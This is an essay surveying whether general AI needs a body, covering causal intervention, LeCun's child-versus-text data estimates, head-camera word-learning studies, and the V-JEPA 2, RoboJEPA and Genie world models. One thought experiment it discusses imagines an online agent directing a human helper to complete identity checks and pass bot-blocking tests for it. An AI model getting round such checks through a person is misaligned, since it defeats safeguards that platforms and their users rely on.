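The most precise argument for interaction comes from the study of causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three kinds of question, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes as seeing, doing and imagining. An example of seeing is what a symptom reveals about a disease, an example of doing is whether an aspirin will cure a headache, and an example of imagining is what would have happened to people who took the aspirin if they had not taken it.

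A sealed machine with two lamps shows why watching a system can't replace acting on it. Each lamp is on half the time, and the two match 90% of the time. In one version, lamp A switches at random and lamp B copies it with 90% reliability. In the other, B switches at random and A copies it.

| What happens | If A controls B | If B controls A |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps are on | 45% | 45% |
| Both lamps are off | 45% | 45% |
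| Only A is on | 5% | 5% |
| Only B is on | 5% | 5% |
| B is on when someone forces A on | 90% | 50% |

The first four rows are identical, so someone who only records which lamps are on could never learn which machine it was, however long they watched. Forcing A on disconnects it from whatever normally switches it. If A controls B, B will still match A 90% of the time, so the observer should see B lit in about eighteen of twenty trials. If B controls A, B will keep switching at random and should be lit in about ten. In Pearl's notation, P(B on | A on) is 0.9 for both machines, but P(B on | do(A on)) is 0.9 if A controls B and 0.5 if B controls A.

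A hidden timer that switches both lamps could also produce the first four rows, and B would again be on half the time after someone forced A on. To tell the timer from the machine in which B controls A, the observer would also have to force B on and watch A.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves in general that, without further assumptions, observations never settle the effects of every possible intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about those effects can be missing. In one family of systems with *n* variables, the information that even unlimited observation fails to supply grows in proportion to *n*², as does the number of pairs of variables. This is a worst case, and real recordings often contain extra clues. Film of the lamps might show which one switches first, for example, though the order alone wouldn't prove causation,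 since a barometer also falls before a storm without causing it.

From here the argument for embodiment runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence must know what its actions would change.
2. Observation alone can't settle this.
3. Language models only observe.
4. Therefore, a general intelligence must be able to act on the world, and language models are not enough.

The third premise is doubtful even for a model that has never acted. Its training text includes reports of other people's interventions, such as trials in which doctors gave aspirin to half the patients. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested what an agent could learn from second-hand experience. They trained it to imitate an expert that faced systems of five linked variables. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected,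 then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then gave the agent new systems in which D was on the strongest path to E. The agent ran the experiments, found the new link and came close to the best possible score.

So an agent can learn how to experiment purely by studying experiments. It still had to run its own experiments when it met a new system, and in follow-up tests observation was no substitute. The causal argument therefore still supports the view that an agent needs some way to intervene when it faces a new problem, but it does not count against learning most things from text beforehand.

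A program can use software tools to intervene, as when it deletes a line of code, reruns the tests and finds that the crash has gone. Showing a different price to each of two random groups of customers is also an intervention. Pearl's definition of intervention doesn't mention a body, and Paolo and colleagues, who make the causal argument against language models, write that an agent's environment may be "digital or physical".

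Tools don't give an agent access to everything. An agent that only edits code can't test how a wet knot tightens unless it asks a person to tie one or runs a good enough simulation. Whether the habit of experimenting carries over from code to knots is an empirical question. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents that transferred their strategy to unfamiliar systems, but always through the same set of controls.

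If AGI requires only the ability to intervene, adding robots would save little or no time, because agents that use software already have that ability. Robots and laboratories could save a lot of time if AGI requires interventions on physical objects in particular, but the mathematics doesn't support that requirement.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan use these points to argue that intelligence needs grounding but not embodiment. They take five established definitions of intelligence and extract four properties that together satisfy all of them. They argue that an agent without a body could have each of these properties, but that three of the four need grounding.

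- **Motivation.** An agent with a goal must rank some states of the world above others. A system that only predicts symbols has no such ranking, so it has to come from outside, for example from people who rate a model's answers. Some theories root intelligence in the struggle to stay alive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is a long and difficult goal, and that another sufficiently difficult goal would serve as well.
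- **Prediction.** This is the one property that doesn't need grounding. Language models learned to imitate human conversation from the statistics of text.
- **Understanding of causality.** The agent must act and see what changes, in an environment with consistent rules. Software tools and the internet can provide this.
- **Learning from experience.** Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go that never touched a board. Ma and Narayanan also list AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is an awkward example, because AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had measured, so it depended on physical data even though it had no body.

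The weak point is the step from these properties to general intelligence. A Go program arguably has all four within Go, since it has a goal, predicts, learns what its moves bring about and improves with practice, but nobody would call it an AGI. Showing that machines can have each property somewhere does not show that one machine can have them all across a wide range of tasks.

Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment partly fills the gap. They imagine a language model on a server that keeps its memory in files, writes its own tools and must earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It might sell bug fixes, process data or charge for access to small programs, then compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. Whether customers pay gives it feedback from outside its own symbols. A human helper moves money, completes identity checks and passes tests that block bots, but only on the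 agent's instructions.

Even if the agent is borrowing a body, that need not count against its intelligence. A manager who runs a warehouse by phone also depends on other people's hands, and we don't think the manager less intelligent for it. A more serious limitation is that Ma and Narayanan assume computing power and energy cost practically nothing. That is fine for showing what is possible, but the example can't show whether a digital agent would reach general intelligence before an embodied one.

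### Whether a body would be faster

*What General Intelligence Requires*, a July 2026 conceptual paper by Subhomoy Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, concludes that the claim of a strict need for a body goes beyond the evidence. The paper is not a systematic review, so its conclusion depends on the quality of its reasoning. Bakshi defends a weaker claim, that embodied experience provides cognitive structures that training on language alone cannot. Part of his evidence is the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work on patients who had lost access to bodily signals and made poor decisions, although they could still reason logically. Their brains had developed with those signals, so the findings are weaker evidence about a machine that never relied on them.

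Some evidence counts against even the weaker claim. Chalmers describes studies by Ellie Pavlick and colleagues in which models trained on text about colors and directions arranged them in nearly the same way as models also trained on images. Language apparently contains at least some of the structure of perception.

Bakshi's account also counts against the way today's robots are trained. The models that control them usually learn words such as "cup" and "gently" from text and pictures on the internet, and only later connect them to movement. Children learn in the opposite order, and Bakshi thinks the order matters. If he is right, and if AGI needs concepts formed in the order children form them, developers would have to start again from sensation and movement and give up much of the head start that language models provide. Paolo and colleagues would keep that head start and add embodied learning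 afterwards. They compare pretraining on internet data to a newborn's built-in expectations. People who agree that AGI needs a body could therefore disagree by many years about when it will arrive.

Ma and Narayanan concede that AI will probably arise first from embodiment. This bears more directly on timelines than any of the arguments that a body is necessary, because it is a claim about speed, but they don't estimate how much time would be saved. Their reason is that a rich simulated world is difficult to build. Their own thought experiment undercuts this reason, since its agent works on the internet, which already exists. If the internet is rich enough for an agent to learn to earn a living, developers can skip the simulated world. A body would then help mainly with physical intuition, which Ma and Narayanan treat as optional, though they think a body may be the only practical way to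 learn it.

Chalmers offers a small piece of evidence on whether access to the physical world would bring general AI sooner. OpenAI tested GPT-4, its 2023 language model, on law school exams and similar tests, both with and without training on images. The version trained on images sometimes did slightly better. Training on still images is a poor substitute for years of handling objects, so the comparison doesn't rule out a larger gain from robots.

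## A child's first four years as a measure of missing data

When OpenAI tested GPT-4 with and without images, the version with images had seen only a little of the physical world. Yann LeCun has estimated how much more of it a child sees. He compares everything that has reached a four-year-old's eyes with everything a language model has read. LeCun's *World Models* (2026), the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, gives these figures:

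| | Four-year-old child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of experience | 16,000 waking hours | 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) |
| Bytes | 2 million optic nerve fibers, each carrying about 1 byte a second | 3 bytes per token |
| Total | about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes | 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes |

By the age of four, the child has taken in 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 2 million bytes per second, or about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. That is about 28% more data than the text contains, and a person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read the text. LeCun concludes that human-level AI requires data from the real world. Brodsky, in *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, quotes him as saying that AI will never reach human level "by just training on text".

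### A ratio that fell from 58 to 1.3

LeCun's earlier estimates gave the child a much larger lead. In January 2024, his *Objective-Driven AI* estimated that each nerve fiber carries 10 bytes a second and that the training text contains 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each. On those figures, the child receives about 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounded to 50. Two months later, LeCun (2024) added that a child takes in more data than a language model within 300 waking hours, or about a month. On his 2026 figures, this takes 12,500 waking hours, or a little over three years.

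Most of the change comes from LeCun's tenfold cut to his estimate of the eye's data rate. A forum post, *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, had compared his older figure with another estimate and arrived at the lower rate, about 2 million bytes a second. The rest of the change comes from the training text, which is 4.5 times larger in the new version.

LeCun drew the same conclusion from both ratios, so it can't depend much on the ratio. A model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have received more bytes than the child, but LeCun would be very unlikely to agree that the model had caught up.

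LeCun's slides also mention that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes, which is about as much as a four-year-old has seen. If language models lacked only that quantity of visual data, developers could quickly supply it. V-JEPA 2, a video model that the slides describe, learned from a million hours of video, more than sixty times what a four-year-old has seen, but the same slides still list clearing the dinner table among the things AI can't do.

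One explanation is that machines don't yet learn well from video. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview, LeCun says he had worked on predicting video for at least ten years before the same approach succeeded with text, and that video proved much harder. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do that usefully for every possible next frame of a video. Another explanation is that recorded video leaves out something a child gets, such as touch or the chance to choose what happens next. If either explanation is right, more bytes of the same kind would not bring AGI much closer.

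### Bytes are not lessons

A byte count measures how much storage a recording takes up. At LeCun's rate, a baby who stares at the ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes. The text of a novel is about half a million bytes, so the baby has taken in as many bytes as fourteen thousand novels contain, but has not learned as much as those novels could teach.

If we could compress the child's visual data a hundredfold and the model's text fourfold without losing anything useful, the child would have about 1.2 × 10¹² bytes and the model about 2.3 × 10¹³, or about twenty times as many. These compression rates are illustrative, but the forum post also suggests that vision carries orders of magnitude less information than the raw figure implies.

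When the podcaster Lex Fridman raised this objection in March 2024, LeCun accepted that language is more compressed but argued that this makes it worse to learn from (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Language models and many video models use self-supervised learning, in which a system hides part of its data and learns to predict that part from the rest. This only works if the parts are related, so a system can learn nothing from a stream of random digits, which can't be compressed at all.

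LeCun is right that redundancy can help, but a child staring at a ceiling also receives redundant data and learns little from it. The value of data depends on how many useful patterns it contains that the learner doesn't already know, and the byte count doesn't measure that.

Counting words gives a better argument for LeCun's side. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child hears over 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure a day and 3,600 words an hour. LeCun's training text contains about 20 trillion words, nearly half a million times as many. A child becomes fluent from far fewer words, so something else must be helping.

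That doesn't mean seeing and touching could replace nearly all of a language model's text, because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which a four-year-old does not. A fairer test gives a model about as much language as a child hears and checks only what it has learned about language. Vong and Lake's *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input* (2025) describes a challenge of this kind that researchers have run with 10 million to 100 million words of text.

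### Blind children and inherited knowledge

All of the child's data in LeCun's comparison comes through the eyes. A child blind from birth gets none of it, yet blindness alone doesn't prevent a child from reaching normal intelligence. LeCun's answer, as Brodsky reports it, is that "for blind children, it's touch".

LeCun doesn't give a byte figure for touch. To match his estimate for sight, a blind child's skin would have to supply 2 million bytes a second for 16,000 hours. At a tenth of that rate, the child would have about an eighth as much data as a language model. So either touch supplies about as much data as sight, or a person can become intelligent with far less sensory data than LeCun's total.

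Blind children can turn a cup over, drop it, and ask what it is, which neither a text corpus nor a video library allows. Their success is evidence against the idea that intelligence needs huge amounts of visual data, but it fits the view that a learner needs to interact with things.

Some of what children know may also come from evolution. A foal can stand within hours of birth, before it has had time to learn how. Human babies are less capable at birth, but some psychologists think they are born with expectations about objects. LeCun himself tells Manyika that human intelligence is specialized and that evolution shaped it for survival. If children inherit part of what they know, their 16,000 hours are only the last stage of a much longer process, and a machine given the same hours might learn much less.

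The human genome is too small to hold a detailed record of the world, though it could hold good rules for learning. It would fit in less than a gigabyte, about a hundred-thousandth of LeCun's figure for a child's visual data. Children seem to learn some physical facts from experience. LeCun says that most six-month-olds don't yet know that unsupported objects fall, whereas ten-month-olds do. In between, babies in high chairs throw their toys on the floor and watch. Once they have learned that objects fall, a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't.

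Timelines depend partly on whether children inherit mainly learning rules or knowledge. Engineers might write a good learning rule in a few years and could then train a machine on a modest amount of data. But if children inherit a lot of detailed knowledge, machines would have to get it some other way, probably from much more data than a child ever sees.

### A neural network that learned from one child's camera

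Researchers can test part of this directly by training a model on what a child saw and heard. Vong, Wang and colleagues did this in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), using recordings from a head-mounted camera that one child wore from 6 to 25 months of age. They had 61 hours of usable video, about 1% of his waking time in that period. From it they took 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, mostly things adults said to him.

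Their model consists of two neural networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for an utterance. During training, the vectors of a frame and an utterance from the same moment move closer together, while those of mismatched pairs move apart. For a batch of *N* matched pairs, with frame vectors *v* and utterance vectors *u*, Vong and Lake write half of the quantity to minimize as:

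loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ) ]

The dot product vᵢ · uᵢ is large when a frame and its utterance have similar vectors, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model gives to the correct utterance for a frame, out of all the utterances in the batch. If someone says "throw the ball" while a ball is in view, training pushes that probability towards 1 and the loss towards 0. The other half of the loss works the same way, but uses the probability of the correct frame for each utterance.

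To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four pictures, and counted how often it chose the picture that matched the word. Guessing would score 25%. They also tested CLIP, a similar model from OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

| Model | 22 concepts, frames from the child's video | 64 concepts, objects on a white background |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the child's video | 61.6% | 34.7% |
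| Same, with frames and utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |

The shuffled version was trained on the same frames and words but scored close to chance, so the model must have learned from which words and sights occurred together. On pictures from the child's own world, the model came within about five points of CLIP with roughly a ten-thousandth as many text examples. Brenden Lake, the senior researcher, told Scientific American that today's models "don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalize in meaningful ways.

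On pictures with white backgrounds, the model trained on the child's data did only moderately better than chance, while CLIP was almost perfect. Much of the apparent saving in data in the first test probably came from training on the same rooms and toys that appeared in the test. CLIP also had trouble in the first test with ambiguous categories such as "floor" and "hand", so that test understates how many words CLIP can match to pictures.

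Some of the model's mistakes show how limited the data is. People mainly said "hand" while the boy was playing with sand, so the model linked the word to sand. A child could look at the speaker, notice where she was pointing, or hold up his own hand and wait for a reaction.

More video improved the results only modestly. Vong and Lake used speech-recognition software to transcribe about 500 hours of recordings from three children, including the first boy. With automatic transcripts, the boy's original videos gave a score of 56.9% on the 22 concepts, and training on about 3.5 times as much data from him raised it to 63.2%. On a new test with 41 concepts, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%. The lowest score was for the child whose parents often talked to each other about things the camera couldn't see.

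Later projects show that much of a child's day is no use for learning words this way. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) started with 478 hours from the same three children and kept 138 for training. Children have to do this sorting themselves, but *BabyVLM-V2* first set aside clips without speech, then used an existing video-and-text model to discard those where the words didn't match the scene well enough.

### Learning depth and motion from 132 hours

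The best results so far are in perception. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 868 hours of head-camera video from 34 children, roughly three months of waking life. The model sees one whole frame and a random 10% of a frame from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the model can use the few visible patches of the second to work out how things have moved.

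Once the model was trained, the researchers got answers from it by changing its input slightly. To find the edges of a cup, for example, they moved one small patch of the cup and checked which parts of the predicted picture moved with it. To judge depth, they gave the model views from two positions and compared how far each point shifted, since nearby points shift more.

The model judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy, and it tracked motion and separated objects about as well as several systems trained on human labels. It also scored nearly 100% on most parts of a simple physics test, in which a hand pushes an object or pulls a support from under it. A prediction passed if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting picture was, so the model didn't have to predict every detail. A version trained on only 132 hours from a single child did about as well on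 most tasks, so these skills need less than 1% of the 16,000 hours that LeCun counts.

Aw and colleagues also trained V-JEPA 2's method on the same children's video. It did noticeably worse on the physics test, although the standard V-JEPA 2, with its much larger training set, came close to 100%. A better method could therefore learn from a few hundred hours what V-JEPA 2's method needed far more video to learn. For these skills, machines were limited by how well they learned rather than by their access to the world.

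None of these models controlled the camera. The kitten that was carried in Held and Hein's carousel also had no control over its movement, and it failed to develop normal vision. This model still learned depth and motion, so a machine apparently doesn't have to move itself to learn these particular skills. It did benefit from a child's choices, because children turn towards interesting things and bring them close to their faces, as Vong and colleagues point out about their own model.

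The result also leaves a role for evolution. The researchers designed the steps for finding objects and judging depth, and they suggest these may correspond to circuits that evolved in the brain. The model learns no word meanings, and the physics test doesn't cover whether it treats a hidden object as still existing.

Psychologists disagree about whether such models explain anything about children. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites an argument by Bowers that the differences between how models train and how children learn undermine any such conclusion. To forecast AI, though, it is enough to know what a machine can learn from the recordings and how many hours it takes. The collection that Aw and colleagues used, which *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes as the largest of its kind, has more than 800 hours of recordings, only about 5% of one child's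 first four years.

### What text already contains

A model trained only on text can learn something about where places are. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested this in 2023 with Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They found a linear formula that turned the models' internal activity in response to place names into latitude and longitude. The formula also worked on places they had not used to find it. They did the same for time, with the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines.

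So a model can learn a rough map of the world without seeing one. People constantly write about which cities are near each other and which wars came first, so this isn't very surprising. The study shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it when it plans a trip. It also provides little evidence about knowledge that people rarely write down, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

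A later study by Qihui Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, covered a wider range of knowledge. It compared ratings of about 4,400 words by people and by language models. Some of the models were trained only on text, and others on images as well. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or familiar a word is. Others covered the senses, such as how much people experience a thing through smell, or movement, such as how much an action involves the foot or hand. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

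The models agreed with people most on qualities that have little to do with the body, less on the senses, and least on movement. Models trained with images were closer to people on features related to vision. We would expect this if text captures part of the physical world and images add some of the rest. But comparing commercial models gives weaker evidence about the value of images than a controlled experiment would, because models trained with and without images also differ in size and other parts of their training.

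The gap is real, but its relevance to AGI forecasts is unclear. A model that misjudges how much of the body is involved in "kick" might control a robot poorly but could still draft a contract or find a bug in a program.

### Whether the saving extends to reasoning

The experiments with children's video give some evidence that sensory data can reduce the amount of learning a machine needs, at least for words and perception. But none of the models had to plan a project or follow a long argument, so the reduction may not carry over to general reasoning.

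The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Brodsky also quotes, gives a reason to doubt that access to the physical world would bring general AI sooner. People spent tens of thousands of years building new concepts on earlier ones to get from what they saw to Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism. Throughout that time, children took in about as much visual data in their first four years as children do today, but none of them discovered electromagnetism from it. A modern student can learn the equations in a term because earlier people wrote them down, and language models learn from the same writing.

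LeCun's slides suggest that reasoning has depended less on sensory data than he expected. In January 2024, he listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for. By April 2026, his examples of what was missing were almost entirely physical. He asked why AI could write code and win the International Mathematical Olympiad but still couldn't clear a table.

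A direct test would be to train two language models on the same text and give the second one video recorded from children's point of view as well. If the second model needed less text to reach the same score in mathematics or law, the video would have helped with reasoning, and developers could estimate how much sooner such data might bring AGI. If it improved only at describing physical scenes, physical data would help robots more than it would help AGI defined without physical tasks.

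Even LeCun does not expect the approach he recommends to reach human-level intelligence soon. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to it.

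## World models trained on video: V-JEPA 2 and AMI Labs

LeCun recommends the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022 while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. A JEPA is a world model, a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, including in response to actions. It can learn mostly from recorded video, which matters for timelines because the video already exists. If recordings contain most of what a machine needs to learn about the physical world, developers don't have to wait for good robots.

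### Predicting a summary instead of a picture

Suppose a video shows a ball rolling behind a tree on a windy day. A model that predicts pixels has to estimate the position of every leaf, which nobody could know, and much of its training goes into such details. A JEPA predicts a numerical summary of the missing part of the video, and the summary can leave out the leaves.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe how Meta trained the best-known model of this type:

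1. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames long, and hides some of them.
2. A neural network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes those vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the vectors of the hidden blocks.
4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip, which gives the correct vectors for comparison.
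5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to make the difference smaller.

In symbols, training minimizes

loss = ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

where *y* is the whole clip, *x* is the clip with blocks hidden, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the positions of the hidden blocks. The bars mean that we subtract one vector from the other and add up the sizes of the differences. If the predictor gives (0.2, 0.7) for a block whose correct vector is (0.1, 0.9), the loss is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

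The other symbols are meant to stop the encoder from giving every clip the same vector, which would bring the loss to zero without the encoder learning anything. The copy Ē uses a running average of the encoder's past weights, and sg ("stop gradient") keeps training from adjusting the copy directly to make the prediction easier.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on a million hours of video, mostly from YouTube, and a million still images. Increasing the number of clips from 2 million to 22 million raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 percentage point, while enlarging the encoder added 1.5 points. In a separate comparison, selecting the more relevant YouTube scenes instead of using all of them added 1.4 points. Accuracy was already about 84% before these changes, which left limited room for improvement, but the results suggest that the choice of video matters at least as much as the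 amount.

V-JEPA 2 also learned something about what people do next. Assran and colleagues trained a small network to predict a cook's next action, one second ahead, from V-JEPA 2's output. The network scored 39.7% on a measure that counts a prediction as correct if the right action is among the top five guesses, against 27.6% for the best earlier system. Accuracy fell for predictions further ahead.

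### Sixty-two hours with a robot arm

A model trained only on video can predict that a rolling ball will keep rolling, but it can't predict what happens if a robot moves its gripper five centimeters to the left, because the video includes no record of commands. So Assran and colleagues added a second stage, in which they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka arm, a common laboratory robot, operated by remote control. That is about one hour of robot data for every 16,000 hours of ordinary video.

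Seven numbers describe the gripper in each frame: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The new predictor takes the current frame's encoding and an action, and learns to predict the next frame's encoding. Its training uses no labels for which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt succeeded. A failed grasp is still useful because it shows what a movement does. The recordings contain interventions as well as observations, although a person chose every intervention.

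To give the robot a task, someone supplies a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the photograph as *z*(goal) and the current camera image as *z*(now), then looks for the action *a* with the smallest value of

distance = ‖ P(*a*, *s*, *z*(now)) − *z*(goal) ‖₁

where *s* is the gripper's current state. It tries 800 random actions in the predictor, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the winning action, takes a new picture and plans again. The method can also plan a sequence of several actions.

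Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories absent from its training data, with ten attempts per task in each. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating robot demonstrations, and with Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video. They ran the Cosmos comparison in only one of the laboratories, where V-JEPA 2's scores were at or below its averages across both.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo | Cosmos |
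|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% | not reported |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% | not reported |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% | 0% |

Octo had been trained on over a million robot recordings, and Cosmos on 20 million hours of video, about twenty times as much as V-JEPA 2. Both usually did worse than V-JEPA 2, so the training method mattered more than the quantity of data. But V-JEPA 2's developers ran the comparison, and they had to adapt Cosmos to robot control, which apparently no one had done before. Cosmos was also so slow that they limited it to 80 candidate actions at a time. It still took four minutes to plan each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. A pick-and-place attempt had 18 steps,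 so planning one took V-JEPA 2 about five minutes and would have taken Cosmos more than an hour.

V-JEPA 2 needed a good deal of human help. For pick-and-place, the researchers supplied three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the finished result. In effect, they had already divided the task into steps. The system was also sensitive to camera position. The robot's base was often out of view, which made it hard to infer which way a command would move the arm, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand to find one that worked. In one test, the movement the model rated best was about half as long as the correct one. Replanning after every step makes such an error less serious, because the robot can cover the remaining distance on its next move.

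### A hundred times more robot data

The strongest successor so far, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), also came from Meta. It keeps an improved V-JEPA encoder fixed and trains a larger predictor of the effects of actions, with 8 billion parameters instead of V-JEPA 2's 300 million. The predictor's training data is 6,692 hours of movement by 12 kinds of robot, including some simulated ones, about 108 times as much robot data as V-JEPA 2 had.

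This time the robot received only a photograph of the final result. The researchers also tested two models that follow written instructions, π0-FAST and π0.5.

| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

V-JEPA 2 scored higher than RoboJEPA, at 65% to 80% against 27%, but it had the two extra photographs. Larger models were more likely to complete a task they had begun. Those with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

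Zholus and colleagues also found that they could predict how much a bigger model would improve. If *C* is the computation used in training, the model's prediction error follows

error = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

where A, α and γ are constants that set how quickly the error falls, and E is the error that remains however much computation developers add. They fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion parameters, and it predicted the errors of the two larger models to within about 0.001 on average. In simulated kitchens, skills also appeared in a regular order as computation increased. Models learned to move the gripper first, then to move while holding something, then to get around an obstacle, and finally to push an object towards a target.

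For robot recordings, E was about 0.2, and the largest models were already close to it, so more computation alone would gain little. Zholus and colleagues lowered E by training the model to predict ten steps ahead instead of two, but they expect that further progress will probably need more robot data with greater variety.

This weakens the case that video can save developers from waiting for robots. Sixty-two hours of robot data were enough for short movements when a person had broken the task into steps. With over a hundred times as many hours, a robot that had to work out the steps itself still failed most of its pick-and-place attempts, and its developers were running short of robot data again.

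### How much of learning depends on a particular body

LeCun's argument requires most knowledge of the physical world to be independent of any particular body. A cup falls off a table in the same way whether a child, a cat or a robot arm pushed it. If a machine can learn this from video, it needs robot data only to learn the effects of its own movements, and that should take much less experience.

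RoboJEPA gives this idea some support. The same network predicts the effects of actions for all 12 kinds of robot. Only a small part of it is specific to each robot, and that part translates the robot's commands and position readings into a common form. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), which compares different kinds of world model, cites an analysis that attributes JEPA's success at physical planning to the combination of taking actions into account and predicting encodings instead of pixels.

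In tests of V-JEPA 2, the robot reached the right place every time but grasped the box in only a quarter of its attempts, often because it did not control the opening of its fingers precisely enough. A camera shows where a hand is but doesn't record how hard the fingers press or when an object begins to slip, so more video might improve a robot's aim without improving its grip much.

Robots' difficulty with grasping objects would delay AGI if the definition includes physical tasks. Knowing how objects behave may be enough for AGI defined without those tasks, and developers already have video recordings that could teach much of that.

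### Practising in generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models use what they have learned to generate worlds that, unlike a recording, respond to what the user does. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced a model that turns a written description into a scene the user can move around in, at 24 frames a second. It produces each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest action, without an explicit three-dimensional model of the scene (TechTalks, *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications*, 2025).

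A program can act in Genie 3's worlds in place of a user. DeepMind put SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in virtual worlds, into warehouses that Genie 3 had generated and told it to find particular objects. According to The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025), SIMA succeeded even though Genie 3 wasn't given SIMA's goal. However, agents could perform only a narrow range of actions, and Genie 3 had trouble when several agents interacted.

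DeepMind followed it with Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, writing that "Understanding and simulating the world is a crucial aspect of building AGI" (quoted in The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*). In one experiment, a Gemini model broke a task into steps, and Genie 4 simulated a humanoid robot carrying them out in a game of checkers. Such simulations are meant for trying out robot tasks before attempting them in reality, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*. A generated video of a robot moving a checker does not show that the real robot could do it.

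World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, instead builds explicit three-dimensional scenes. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that can make such a scene from anywhere from one to dozens of photographs. A robotics team could photograph a real kitchen and let a robot practise in a digital copy of it.

Genie 3 generates its worlds in real time, so a single session gives an agent one minute of practice per minute. Practising faster than real time, an advantage that supporters of simulation often cite, would require running many sessions at once. A thousand sessions would give an agent about 17 hours of practice every minute, but they would not help it finish a long task any sooner, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

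The sessions are also very short, long enough to practise opening a fridge but not cooking dinner. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes. Google's page lists about one minute of continuous use, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), while the older Genie 3 now allows up to three.

### When the simulator is wrong

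An agent learns whatever works in the world where it practises. If simulated cups stick to any gripper that touches them, the agent will learn a careless grip, and more practice will only reinforce it. A Go program doesn't have this problem, because its simulated board follows the same rules as a real one.

Google lists complex physical interactions and long-term consistency among Genie 4's unsolved problems. Mynavi News reports that objects can change position or appearance during long sessions or after many edits. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* says that Genie 3 can't simulate real places with perfect accuracy. These sources don't quantify the errors, but Meta's robot tests give some idea of their practical effect. When a robot planned its movements with video generated by Cosmos, it reached the right point in eight of ten attempts but grasped no cups and completed no pick-and-place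 attempts. A simulator can therefore be good enough for moving an arm through empty space but nearly useless for handling objects.

Small errors also build up, because each prediction starts from the one before. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each step right and never recovers from a mistake. It has an 83% chance of still being right after 18 steps, but only a 37% chance after 100.

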